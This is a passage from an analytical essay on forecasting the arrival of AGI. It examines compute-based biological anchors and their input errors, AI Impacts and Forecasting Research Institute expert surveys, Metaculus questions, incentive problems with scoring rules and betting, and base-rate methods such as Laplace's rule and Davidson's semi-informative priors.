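If an ideal judge couldn't tell a model's text from a scientist's over the length of a scientific paper, the model could presumably write the paper in the scientist's place. The forecaster picks a length, works out how small the model's error must be, and uses the scaling law to find the computation required. Epoch's default settings gave a median date in the early 2030s.

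This bases the requirement on measurements of real AI systems, which is better than basing it on a count of worms, but the result depends heavily on the length of text chosen. In the best-known scaling law, the gap between the model's error and the lowest possible error shrinks roughly as computation to the power of −0.15, so a text ten times longer requires about three million times more computation. Epoch treats the result as an upper limit because an AI system might do good science without being able to imitate a scientist word for word.

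### How much an error in the requirement matters

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the waiting time is

years to wait = log(required / available) / log(yearly growth)

In *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time*, John Crox (2025) estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, that automating the whole economy would take 2 × 10³², or 200,000 times as much, and that the supply of effective FLOP was growing about 12-fold a year. At that rate, the supply would reach the required level in 4.9 years (log 200,000 / log 12 = 5.3 / 1.08), which gives late 2029.

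If the requirement is ten times higher than assumed, the top of the fraction rises by one, and the date moves later by one divided by the base-10 logarithm of yearly growth. That is 0.85 years at 15-fold growth and 1.6 years at 4.2-fold growth. The faster rate is a little above recent estimates and assumes that physical computation grows fivefold and algorithms become three times more efficient each year. Growth would fall to roughly the slower rate if spending stopped rising while a dollar bought 40 percent more computation each year and algorithms kept improving at the same pace (1.4 × 3 = 4.2).

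| Yearly growth in effective compute | Requirement 10 times higher | 1,000 times higher | 10¹⁷ times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 43 years |
| 4.2-fold | 1.6 years | 4.8 years | 27 years |
| 15-fold | 0.85 years | 2.6 years | 14 years |

The last column shows the distance from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. A forecaster who doesn't know whether AI needs as much computation as one childhood or as the whole history of animal life is uncertain by a factor of a hundred thousand trillion. At 15-fold annual growth, that factor changes the date by only about 14 years. A factor of a thousand, the gap between neighbouring horizon anchors, changes it by less than three.

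Criticisms of a single anchor therefore often change the date less than one might expect. Cotra's evolution anchor covers the animals' nervous systems but not the world they evolved in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists one critic's estimate that including the Earth in the simulation would raise the requirement to 10⁴⁵ FLOP. That is ten thousand times higher, but at 15-fold annual growth it adds only about three and a half years, and to an anchor with a tenth of the weight. Another critic, who would simulate the Earth molecule by molecule, gets 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The formula then adds 16 years, but only if 15-fold growth could continue long enough to multiply effective compute by another 10¹⁹, which is not credible.

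### When growth slows

Money is the most obvious limit on growth in compute. Crox found that each year companies were spending about 2.5 times more on their largest training runs and hardware was becoming 35 to 60 percent more cost-effective. He expected the leading systems of 2027 to need data centres costing about $10 billion. At 2.5-fold growth, that cost would reach $156 billion in 2030 and nearly $1 trillion in 2032, and companies would need roughly as much again to serve customers. Crox thought the pace could last only until about 2030 unless AGI looked very close by then. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a similar forecast, with growth in compute starting to slow in about four years.

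Companies have some room to enlarge training runs without buying more computers. One estimate in the discussion of Crox's article put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $400 million, compared with the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. A company that gave most of its computers to a single training run could make it about ten times larger, but it could do this only once, and a tenfold increase equals less than a year of recent growth.

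Electricity could become a limit at about the same time. Crox expected training in 2027 to draw from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts, which he considered feasible, but he saw significant obstacles to using ten to a hundred times more computation. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year and chips use 30 percent less energy per operation each year, the power needed roughly triples annually. Demand of one gigawatt in 2027 would grow to about 30 gigawatts in 2030, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors.

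Chips are the hardest of the three limits to forecast, because their supply depends partly on politics. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, so governments could restrict them, as a commenter on Cotra's 2022 update pointed out. Cotra's forecast left out such interventions. If an agreement between governments delayed AI by 20 years, her date would be wrong even if every anchor were right.

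A slowdown delays the dates for distant requirements much more than those for near ones. The next table starts at the end of 2026 and assumes 15-fold growth until the end of 2030, followed by one of three rates. In the 2-fold case, better algorithms also become harder to find, which is plausible because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

| Effective compute still needed | 15-fold growth continues | Slows to 4.2-fold | Slows to 2-fold |
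|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ times more | spring 2030 | spring 2030 | spring 2030 |
| 10⁸ times more | autumn 2033 | spring 2036 | end of 2041 |
| 10¹² times more | early 2037 | autumn 2042 | early 2055 |

Not knowing how much computing power AGI requires matters less while computing power is growing fast. If AGI requires no more than companies can use to train a model by about 2030, the exact amount changes its date fairly little. If it requires more, the possible dates spread over decades. Compute-based forecasts therefore tend to put a lot of probability on the next several years and then have a long tail.

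Cotra's 2022 distribution has this shape. She gave almost 4 percentage points of probability a year to 2036–2040 but only 1 point a year to the 2040s. Some readers thought the drop was too steep. She replied that once companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on each system, they would struggle to keep raising that amount quickly. The readers agreed that growth would slow, but thought she was too sure it would happen around 2040. If she had spread the slowdown over more possible years, the probability would have fallen more gradually.

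### Does the brain tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected the whole method in a December 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the computation AI needs depends on how people build it, and that evolution built the brain in a completely different way. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky thought the year when computers match the brain's operations per second was no more informative. He expected researchers to find new methods that would change the computation required by an amount no one could project from past algorithmic progress.

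He also pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. In Alexander's 2022 paraphrase of the debate, Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the end of the world someone will publish another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away. In the same paraphrase, Open Philanthropy replies that Cotra's method, applied in earlier years, would also have given a date around 2050. That would answer the objection that the predicted date always moves later, but it doesn't show that 2050 is correct.

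An episode from 2022 supports Yudkowsky's point about relevance. Cotra had assumed that the amount of training data must grow as the size of the network to the power of 0.8. DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla then found that it should grow in direct proportion to size. Developers could now train better systems for the same money, which ought to bring AGI closer. But Cotra had based the network's size on the brain, and a network of that size now seemed to need more data, so her method gave a later date. Commenters on her update rightly found it backwards for an improvement in training to delay the forecast.

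Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that most of the critique attacked assumptions Cotra had not made. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses people had found but still considered the method useful for setting limits on the date. Developers may eventually be able to afford enough computation to build transformative AI by scaling up existing methods, and it should arrive sooner if they find something better. So the anchors that require the most computation suggest roughly how late transformative AI could plausibly be, even if nobody builds it by imitating a brain.

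This is a reasonable defence of a loose upper limit. The limit still depends on compute continuing to grow and on existing methods being able to do the job. Cotra gave an 80 percent chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computation. But the forecast was a poor guide to how early AI could arrive. Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Someone who used it in 2020 to decide whether to prepare for AI in the early 2030s would have thought its arrival by then unlikely.

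Yudkowsky's prediction about new methods has not come true so far. Alexander finds that progress has remained fairly smooth and that scaling laws have mostly held, except that time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when developers started giving models more computation while they answered questions. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s even if existing methods were too slow to get there by then, because researchers would find better ones first. That forecast now looks closer to the truth than Cotra's original median.

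### The inputs that proved wrong

Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 percent, according to the comparison by Crox that Alexander uses. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't work on it directly, as they can on a narrow test like that one. Later work found that progress is up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction.

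Cotra also underestimated how fast physical computation would grow. Alexander says her projections of spending and hardware prices were impressively close, but that she left out the increasing length of training runs. He puts the total growth she expected at 3.6-fold a year. Crox gives 2.5-fold for the later version of Cotra's model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, and her own long-run inputs also multiply to about 2.5.

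A simplified calculation shows how much these errors mattered. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in her forecast at about twelve factors of ten. This table divides that distance by different growth rates, starting in mid-2020.

| Growth rate used | Yearly growth | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run inputs | 2.5-fold | about 2051 |
| The same, with Hernandez and Brown's rate unadjusted | 3.1-fold | about 2045 |
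| The same, with actual algorithmic progress | 5.6-fold | about 2036 |
| Actual growth in both algorithms and physical compute | 10.7-fold | about 2032 |

So her adjustment to a single published number shifted the date by about six years, and the two errors in growth together shifted it by nearly twenty. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast, and the blogger nostalgebraist noted at the time how little evidence supported her estimate of it. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that she had entered growth rates as single numbers when she should have given them ranges. This mattered because the growth rate determined how many years each factor of ten in the computing requirement added to the forecast. She had spread her uncertainty over 17 of these factors, each of which added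 only a few years, and had allowed for almost no uncertainty in the rate itself.

Alexander takes some comfort from how few corrections the forecast needed, but those corrections test only the growth rate. Nobody has built AGI, so nobody knows whether it was twelve factors of ten away. In Crox's update of Davidson's model, his judgement about how much computing power AGI requires moved the date more than the measured growth did. New growth figures alone moved it from 2040 to late 2034, a lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. Crox had based the lower requirement on his estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research, a figure he admitted was hard to support with evidence.

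The central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues, who want independent groups to test these models as rigorously as climate and economic models. Such groups could compare the projected growth in spending, hardware and algorithms with the actual figures every year. But they would have no comparable way to test the estimate of how much computing power is required until a company had met that requirement.

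## The view that pooled judgement gives a date

Trend lines and compute models leave out much of what people in the field know. One researcher may have watched a promising method fail for two years, and another may have seen an unpublished result that changes what she expects. Their guesses about the date can take that evidence into account. Some forecasters therefore ask many informed people for probabilities and combine the answers, hoping that mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

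How much cancels depends on how far people make the same mistakes. Suppose each person's date is typically wrong by 20 years. If the errors are unrelated, the average of 1,714 answers will typically be wrong by 20/√1714, or about half a year. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula for n people becomes

typical error of the average = 20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors (ρ) is 0.25, their average is typically wrong by ten years, and asking another million people would barely reduce that error. AI researchers read the same papers and saw ChatGPT appear in the same month, so their errors are probably correlated to some degree.

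### AI Impacts' surveys

The longest-running attempt is a series of four surveys, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes as the largest of its kind. The organisers write to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. They drew names from two venues in 2016 and 2022, and from six since then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 they had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent.

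| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | FAOL later than HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the last of these surveys only in September 2026, so its answers predate nearly two years of progress. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10 percent, then removed people they had invited by mistake. They think the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on.

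That could make the date later than a more balanced sample would give. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers see more of the newest systems, but they also chose to work there and often have a financial stake in fast progress. Including more of them would add new evidence and probably a new bias.

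Critics have concentrated on the bias that could come from people not replying. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested that if researchers worried about AI were three times as likely to reply as others, the true share giving at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad would be about 20 percent, not 40. Dates would be biased in the same way. If half of those who replied expected HLMI before some year, and such people were three times as likely to reply as others, only a quarter of all researchers would expect it by then.

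AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives good reasons to doubt a bias that large. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50, and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction as everyone else, though that comparison concerns risk rather than dates. The organisers also found that people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia replied at 84 percent of the overall rate and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents, a bias that would make the survey's dates too late.

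### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent in the survey gives three points on a probability curve, not the full curve. Half give the number of years until they think a milestone will be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. The other half give its probability within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, though the HLMI question uses 40 instead of 50. The table shows the median raw answers from 2023, as reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

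| Milestone | Asked for years: wait until 10%, 50% and 90% | Asked for probabilities: chance within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% |

Respondents asked for years typically put an even chance of HLMI 20 years away, while those asked for probabilities typically put it 40 years away. When Grace and colleagues combined each group's answers, the waits were 17 and 34 years. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported waits of 29 and 46 years for the previous survey. In both surveys, changing the form of the question moved the date by 17 years, more than the researchers' combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate answers, so the organisers weight them equally.

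To combine the two halves, they first turn each person's three answers into a curve. They use the gamma distribution, which starts at zero and has two adjustable numbers, for shape and scale. A program finds the numbers that minimise the sum of squared differences between the curve and the three answers. Two numbers usually can't match three answers exactly, and some fits are bad. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent.

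Adamczewski repeated the analysis with curves that pass through all three answers. This improved each curve but hardly changed the combined forecast, which depended much more on how he combined the curves.

The usual method takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose five researchers give FAOL a 1, 2, 10, 60 and 95 percent chance by some date. The median is 10 percent, but the two high answers raise the mean to 34. In the real data, the median gives lower probabilities than the mean in early years and higher ones later, so its curve is steeper. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be useless, because the organisers record "never" as 100 million years, which makes the mean wait for an even chance of FAOL 784,000 years.

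The next table compares the published results with Adamczewski's preferred analysis, which takes medians and treats HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

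The same survey can therefore support 2047, 2073 or 2116 as the date by which researchers think full automation has a 50 percent chance. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean. Another method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 10 percent and another lowers her answer from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5 to 5.05 percent, but the geometric method's result falls from 3.2 to 1 percent. The geometric method fails on this survey because many people answered exactly 0 or 100 percent, and a single such answer determines the pooled result.

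None of these methods removes the disagreement. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1 percent chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, many answers are close to zero and many are close to 100 percent. A combined probability of about 50 percent would then be an average of two opposed groups, in which few people think the odds are even. Respondents seem to underestimate this disagreement, since only 10 percent told Grace and colleagues that they disagreed a lot with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

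### Why HLMI and FAOL are 69 years apart

Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. The survey software assigned the questions at random, so the people asked about occupations weren't a more cautious group. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asked what respondents could imagine happening in the decades between the two dates, with machines doing AI research better than people for two generations while some jobs stayed out of reach.

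Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. A rough calculation suggests that this assumption can't explain much of the gap. The typical respondent gave HLMI a 50 percent chance within 40 years if there was no disruption, but gave FAOL only a 10 percent chance within 50 years. Disruption alone could explain the difference only if it were at least 80 percent likely, since a 20 percent chance of no disruption times a 50 percent chance of HLMI is 10 percent.

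The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before giving a date for FAOL, people estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a hard case will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. The occupations they named were most often in computer and mathematical work, which includes their own jobs. Some people may also have thought about physical work only when asked about occupations, or given the date when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked not to.

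Whichever explanation is right, most respondents probably don't have a settled date in mind. They work one out when asked, and the question affects their answer. Adamczewski allows that expert opinion here may be "undefined or unstable", but he still recommends publishing one combined figure, because readers will otherwise choose whichever result they prefer. Of seven works he found citing either result, six gave only the HLMI date. A combined figure prevents this selective citation, but it is a compromise between two incompatible answers, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be accurate.

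The revisions raise a similar doubt. Between 2022 and 2023 the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL 48 years earlier. The survey also covers specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average. Eleven of them moved later. If researchers had come to expect all AI progress to be faster, the task dates would probably have moved further. The wait for HLMI fell by over a third, from 38 years to 24, and the same proportional fall would have moved the date for a task ten years away nearly three years earlier. Forecasts for vague, distant milestones seem to depend more on the general mood than forecasts for concrete tasks do.

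These problems weaken the surveys more as a source of dates than as evidence of researchers' opinions. The HLMI question has kept the same form, so the effect of that form should largely cancel when one survey is compared with the next. The surveys show that researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, since even the version of the question that produces later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than both versions combined had given in 2022.

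### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether they have changed their minds, which surveying a new sample each year cannot do. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, runs such a panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

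A panel's forecast date can depend on a condition that readers overlook. Suppose a panel gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median arrival date of 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is then only 40 percent, half of the 80 percent. It reaches 50 percent some years later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent. That later date is the one comparable with the median of an unconditional forecast.

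The threshold for AGI can matter even more. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, defining AGI as AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 percent said such a system already existed, and another 44 percent expected one within five years. The sample is small and the wording leaves a lot to individual judgement, but a researcher could consistently say that AGI exists by this definition and that HLMI is decades away.

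The institute's panelists disagree even when the event is much clearer. In 2025 the institute asked whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less, according to figures cited by Sarma and colleagues.

#### The scenario question

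The institute also described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one with rapid progress. It asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario came closest to what had happened, and the average answer was 23 percent. The institute's report first presented this as the experts' probability of rapid progress. After readers objected, the institute corrected the report to describe 23 percent as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, one reader credited titotal, the critic of AI 2027's curve, with an important role in getting the wording corrected.

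The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose an outcome can differ greatly from the probability she gives that outcome. One expert might think there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress so obvious that the whole panel would recognise it. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. Both would answer 23 percent, so readers can't recover the probability from the answer without knowing how much panelists expect one another to disagree.

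#### Wording and very small probabilities

The institute found an even larger effect of wording in a 2023 study of existential risk. College graduates estimated the risk from AI in different ways, and those who first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues report that answers to the different versions differed by a factor of nearly a million. They think AI researchers' training in mathematics might reduce the effect, and that researchers who have thought more about the risk tend to give higher figures anyway.

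For dates, this is mainly a problem at the early end of the forecast. Whether someone gives AGI next year a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million doesn't affect their median, but it matters to a government deciding whether to prepare for it. A survey could get either answer from the same person by changing the examples.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts. It updates its combined forecast continuously and tries to define each event precisely enough to determine whether it has happened. It has two well-known questions on general AI, one about a "weakly general" system and a stricter one about the first general AI system.

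To count as weakly general AI, a single system must pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), do well on a language-reasoning benchmark and the mathematics section of a US university entrance exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. The stricter question requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, score highly on academic exam questions and programming problems, and control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

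These criteria are less ambiguous than "every task", but they replace the milestone people care about with a list of tests. A system could transform scientific research and still fail the stricter test because robot hands weren't good enough, so any median for the stricter question is partly a forecast of robotics. A system could also pass every test without being able to run a company, let alone take power from governments.

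Metaculus's medians have moved in both directions. The median for the stricter question was decades away in 2020, fell to about 2031 by the end of 2024, and rose to about 2033 over the next year or so. Part of that rise could happen without forecasters changing their minds, since time had passed without the event. The long fall before it shows that their beliefs did change, and it means that most of them had been badly surprised, whatever date turns out to be right.

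Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. Their records so far therefore give little reason to favour either group's date.

### Rewarding forecasts of distant events

Forecasting sites usually reward accuracy with a scoring rule that makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q. Under a common rule, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

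p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term. The second is zero only if she reports what she believes, but it is small for moderate errors. If careful work would lead her to an estimate of 40 percent and she skips the work and enters 50, the error adds 0.01 to her expected penalty. On a scale where the maximum penalty is $100, that is $1. If the question is about AGI by 2050 and she discounts future money at 5 percent a year, that dollar is worth about 31 cents to her at the end of 2026, and few people would spend an evening on research for that amount.

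Betting markets have the same difficulty. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2050 costs 50 cents today. A trader who thinks the true chance is 60 percent expects a 20 percent profit, but if the money is tied up for 24 years, that is less than 0.8 percent a year. She would earn more from a savings account, so the price can stay wrong. The incentive to bet on a takeover is weaker still, because someone who bets correctly may never be able to collect. AI Impacts' surveys don't reward accuracy, since respondents receive the same $50 whatever they answer.

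Reciprocal scoring is meant to solve this by paying people for predicting one another's forecasts. An organiser puts skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, asks everyone to predict the other group's median, and can pay them the same week. If each forecaster expects the other group to be well informed and to answer seriously, her own best estimate of the date is also a sensible guess at their median, so she has a reason to work on it.

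The method works worst when one forecaster has evidence the others lack, which is when pooling is supposed to be most useful. Suppose a researcher has seen unpublished results that convince her AGI will arrive in 2030, and she expects the other group, which hasn't seen them, to say 2045. She scores best by answering 2045, so the combined forecast leaves out her evidence. Forecasters who don't want to do the work could also copy a well-known figure, such as the latest AI Impacts median, and score well if the others do the same.

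The institute's scenario question reduces this problem by asking about the panel's opinion in 2030 rather than today. By then panelists will have seen several more years of AI progress, so someone with good private evidence can expect the others to agree with her. She has to wait about four years to be paid, which is tolerable. For a question about AGI in 2050, the organiser would have to choose between an early vote, when the evidence might still be hidden or disputed, and a late one, which would again mean a long wait for payment.

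## The view that only base rates and wide ranges are justified

Rewording a survey question or assuming a different growth rate can move a forecast date by nearly two decades, so some forecasters conclude that the evidence can't support any particular date. They would start from base rates, such as how often research fields achieve goals as ambitious as AGI, and spread the probability over many decades.

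### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest base-rate forecast treats each past year of AI research as a failed attempt. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the mathematics to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

Suppose every year of research has the same chance, q, of producing AGI. Nobody knows q, and at the start every value between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, so after n failures the low values of q are more credible than the high ones. The chance of success next year is the average of q, weighted by that credibility:

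∫q(1 − q)ⁿ dq / ∫(1 − q)ⁿ dq = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

The field of AI is usually said to have begun with a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2026 it will have gone 70 years without producing AGI. That makes the chance of AGI in 2027 one in 72. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, the chance for 2028 is one in 73, and so on. The chance that it doesn't arrive in any of the next ten years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which equals 71/81. That leaves a chance of 10/81, or about 12 percent, that AGI arrives by the end of 2036.

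Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did the same calculation from 2020 and got 20 percent by 2036. He rejected the rule because it gives AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year, before there have been any failures. Someone using it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91 percent. That figure would have been 99 percent if each month counted as an attempt, and 83 percent if each two-year period did.

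The choice of unit hardly matters after 70 years, since all three versions now give 12 or 13 percent for the next decade. But the absurd starting point still inflates the answer, because the rule counts past failure as the only reason to doubt that AGI is close. Even in 1956, people could have guessed that such an ambitious project would take a long time.

### Davidson's generalisation

Davidson's solution is to choose a more sensible chance of success in the first year, p. In the version he uses most, the hazard rate after n years of failure is

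hazard rate = 1/(1/p + n)

This is as if the field had made 1/p imaginary attempts before 1956 and one had succeeded. The hazard rate is then the share of successes among all attempts, imaginary and real. Laplace's rule is the special case where p is 1/2.

If p is 1/300, the hazard rate after 70 years is 1/370. The same cancellation as before gives a probability of 10/379, or about 2.6 percent, over the next ten years. The table shows other values, all calculated from the end of 2026.

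| First-year chance (p) | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% | 71 |
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 7.8% | 119 |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 169 |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% | 369 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1,069 |

Seventy years of failure are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. If the yearly chance started at 1 in 300, they lower it only from 0.33 to 0.27 percent. Even when Davidson counts each failure double, the ten-year chance falls only to 2.2 percent. Someone who puts the chance of AGI in the next decade below 1 percent must therefore believe that a sensible person in 1956 would have expected AGI to take many centuries, because the field's record alone doesn't justify so low a figure.

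### Choosing a reference class

The result therefore depends almost entirely on p, which Davidson estimated from four reference classes, groups of cases that resemble AGI in some way.

| Reference class | Davidson's evidence or assumption | First-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 25% succeed within a century or, more optimistically, 50% within 50 years | 1/300 or 1/50 |
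| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten candidates, with fewer than 0.5 expected to succeed per decade | below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in history | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | about 1/170 |

He considered the first class the most relevant, but his 11 historical examples, which took a median of 75 years, were all successes, so he lowered his estimate. The conjectures have the best data, but he trusted them least because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and called all of the arguments fairly weak.

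AGI belongs to all four classes and to many others, and no calculation can show which is right. This is known as the reference-class problem. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, pointed out that the same p should also apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson had tried to allow for this with his second class, since a high p for every such project would imply implausibly many transformative inventions. But the limit he got depends on how many projects he counted and how many he expected to succeed, and he put little trust in the exact number.

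The starting date is also a choice. Someone could count from 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols, or from 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 2.6 percent counting from 1650 and 27 percent counting from 2000. With p at 1/300, the figures are 1.5 and 3 percent. The date matters much less when p is low because the years without AGI change the estimate less.

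### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research now involves far more people and computers than a year in the 1960s did, so it should arguably count as more than one attempt. Davidson's second method counts each 1 percent increase in total AI research to date as an attempt. He chose the chance of success per attempt so that a field growing by 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before.

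The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, which makes each calendar year worth about 2.5 ordinary years. The 70 years of failure become 174, and the next ten years become 25. With p at 1/300, the chance of AGI in those ten years is then

25 / (300 + 174 + 25 − 1) = 5 percent

Growth increases both the number of past failures and the number of attempts still to come, but the 300 in the denominator stays the same, so the chance rises.

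The third method counts each 1 percent increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. To compare this with research, Davidson used the AlexNet study that Cotra also used. In that study, the computation required halved about five and a half times while total AI research roughly doubled, so he equated five doublings of computing power with one doubling of research.

If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, each year counts as nearly eight ordinary ones. If this growth began in 2020 and lasts until 2036, the ten-year chance is about 12 percent. If it instead slows to 1.4-fold a year after 2030, the chance is about 7 percent. The table compares these figures with Davidson's central estimates, which cover a longer period.

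| What counts as an attempt | Chance in 2027–2036, with p at 1/300 | Davidson's central estimate for 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 2.6% | 4% |
| Research effort | 5% | 8% |
| Computing power | 7–12% | 15% |

His compute estimate is higher partly because he gave half the weight to versions that start counting much later, when training runs first used about as much computation as a brain does in two weeks.

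Davidson combined the three methods and gave a 10 percent initial weight to AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that would have predicted AGI before 2020. This gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found reasonable gave chances from 1 to 18 percent by 2036. He chose the weights by intuition, so this range also reflects his judgement.

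### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. If there is nothing special about the moment when someone observes it, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in its lifetime. There is a 95 percent chance that it falls somewhere between 2.5 and 97.5 percent of the way through. At the first of those points, the time remaining is 39 times the time elapsed, and at the second it is 1/39 of it, so

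past / 39 < future < 39 × past

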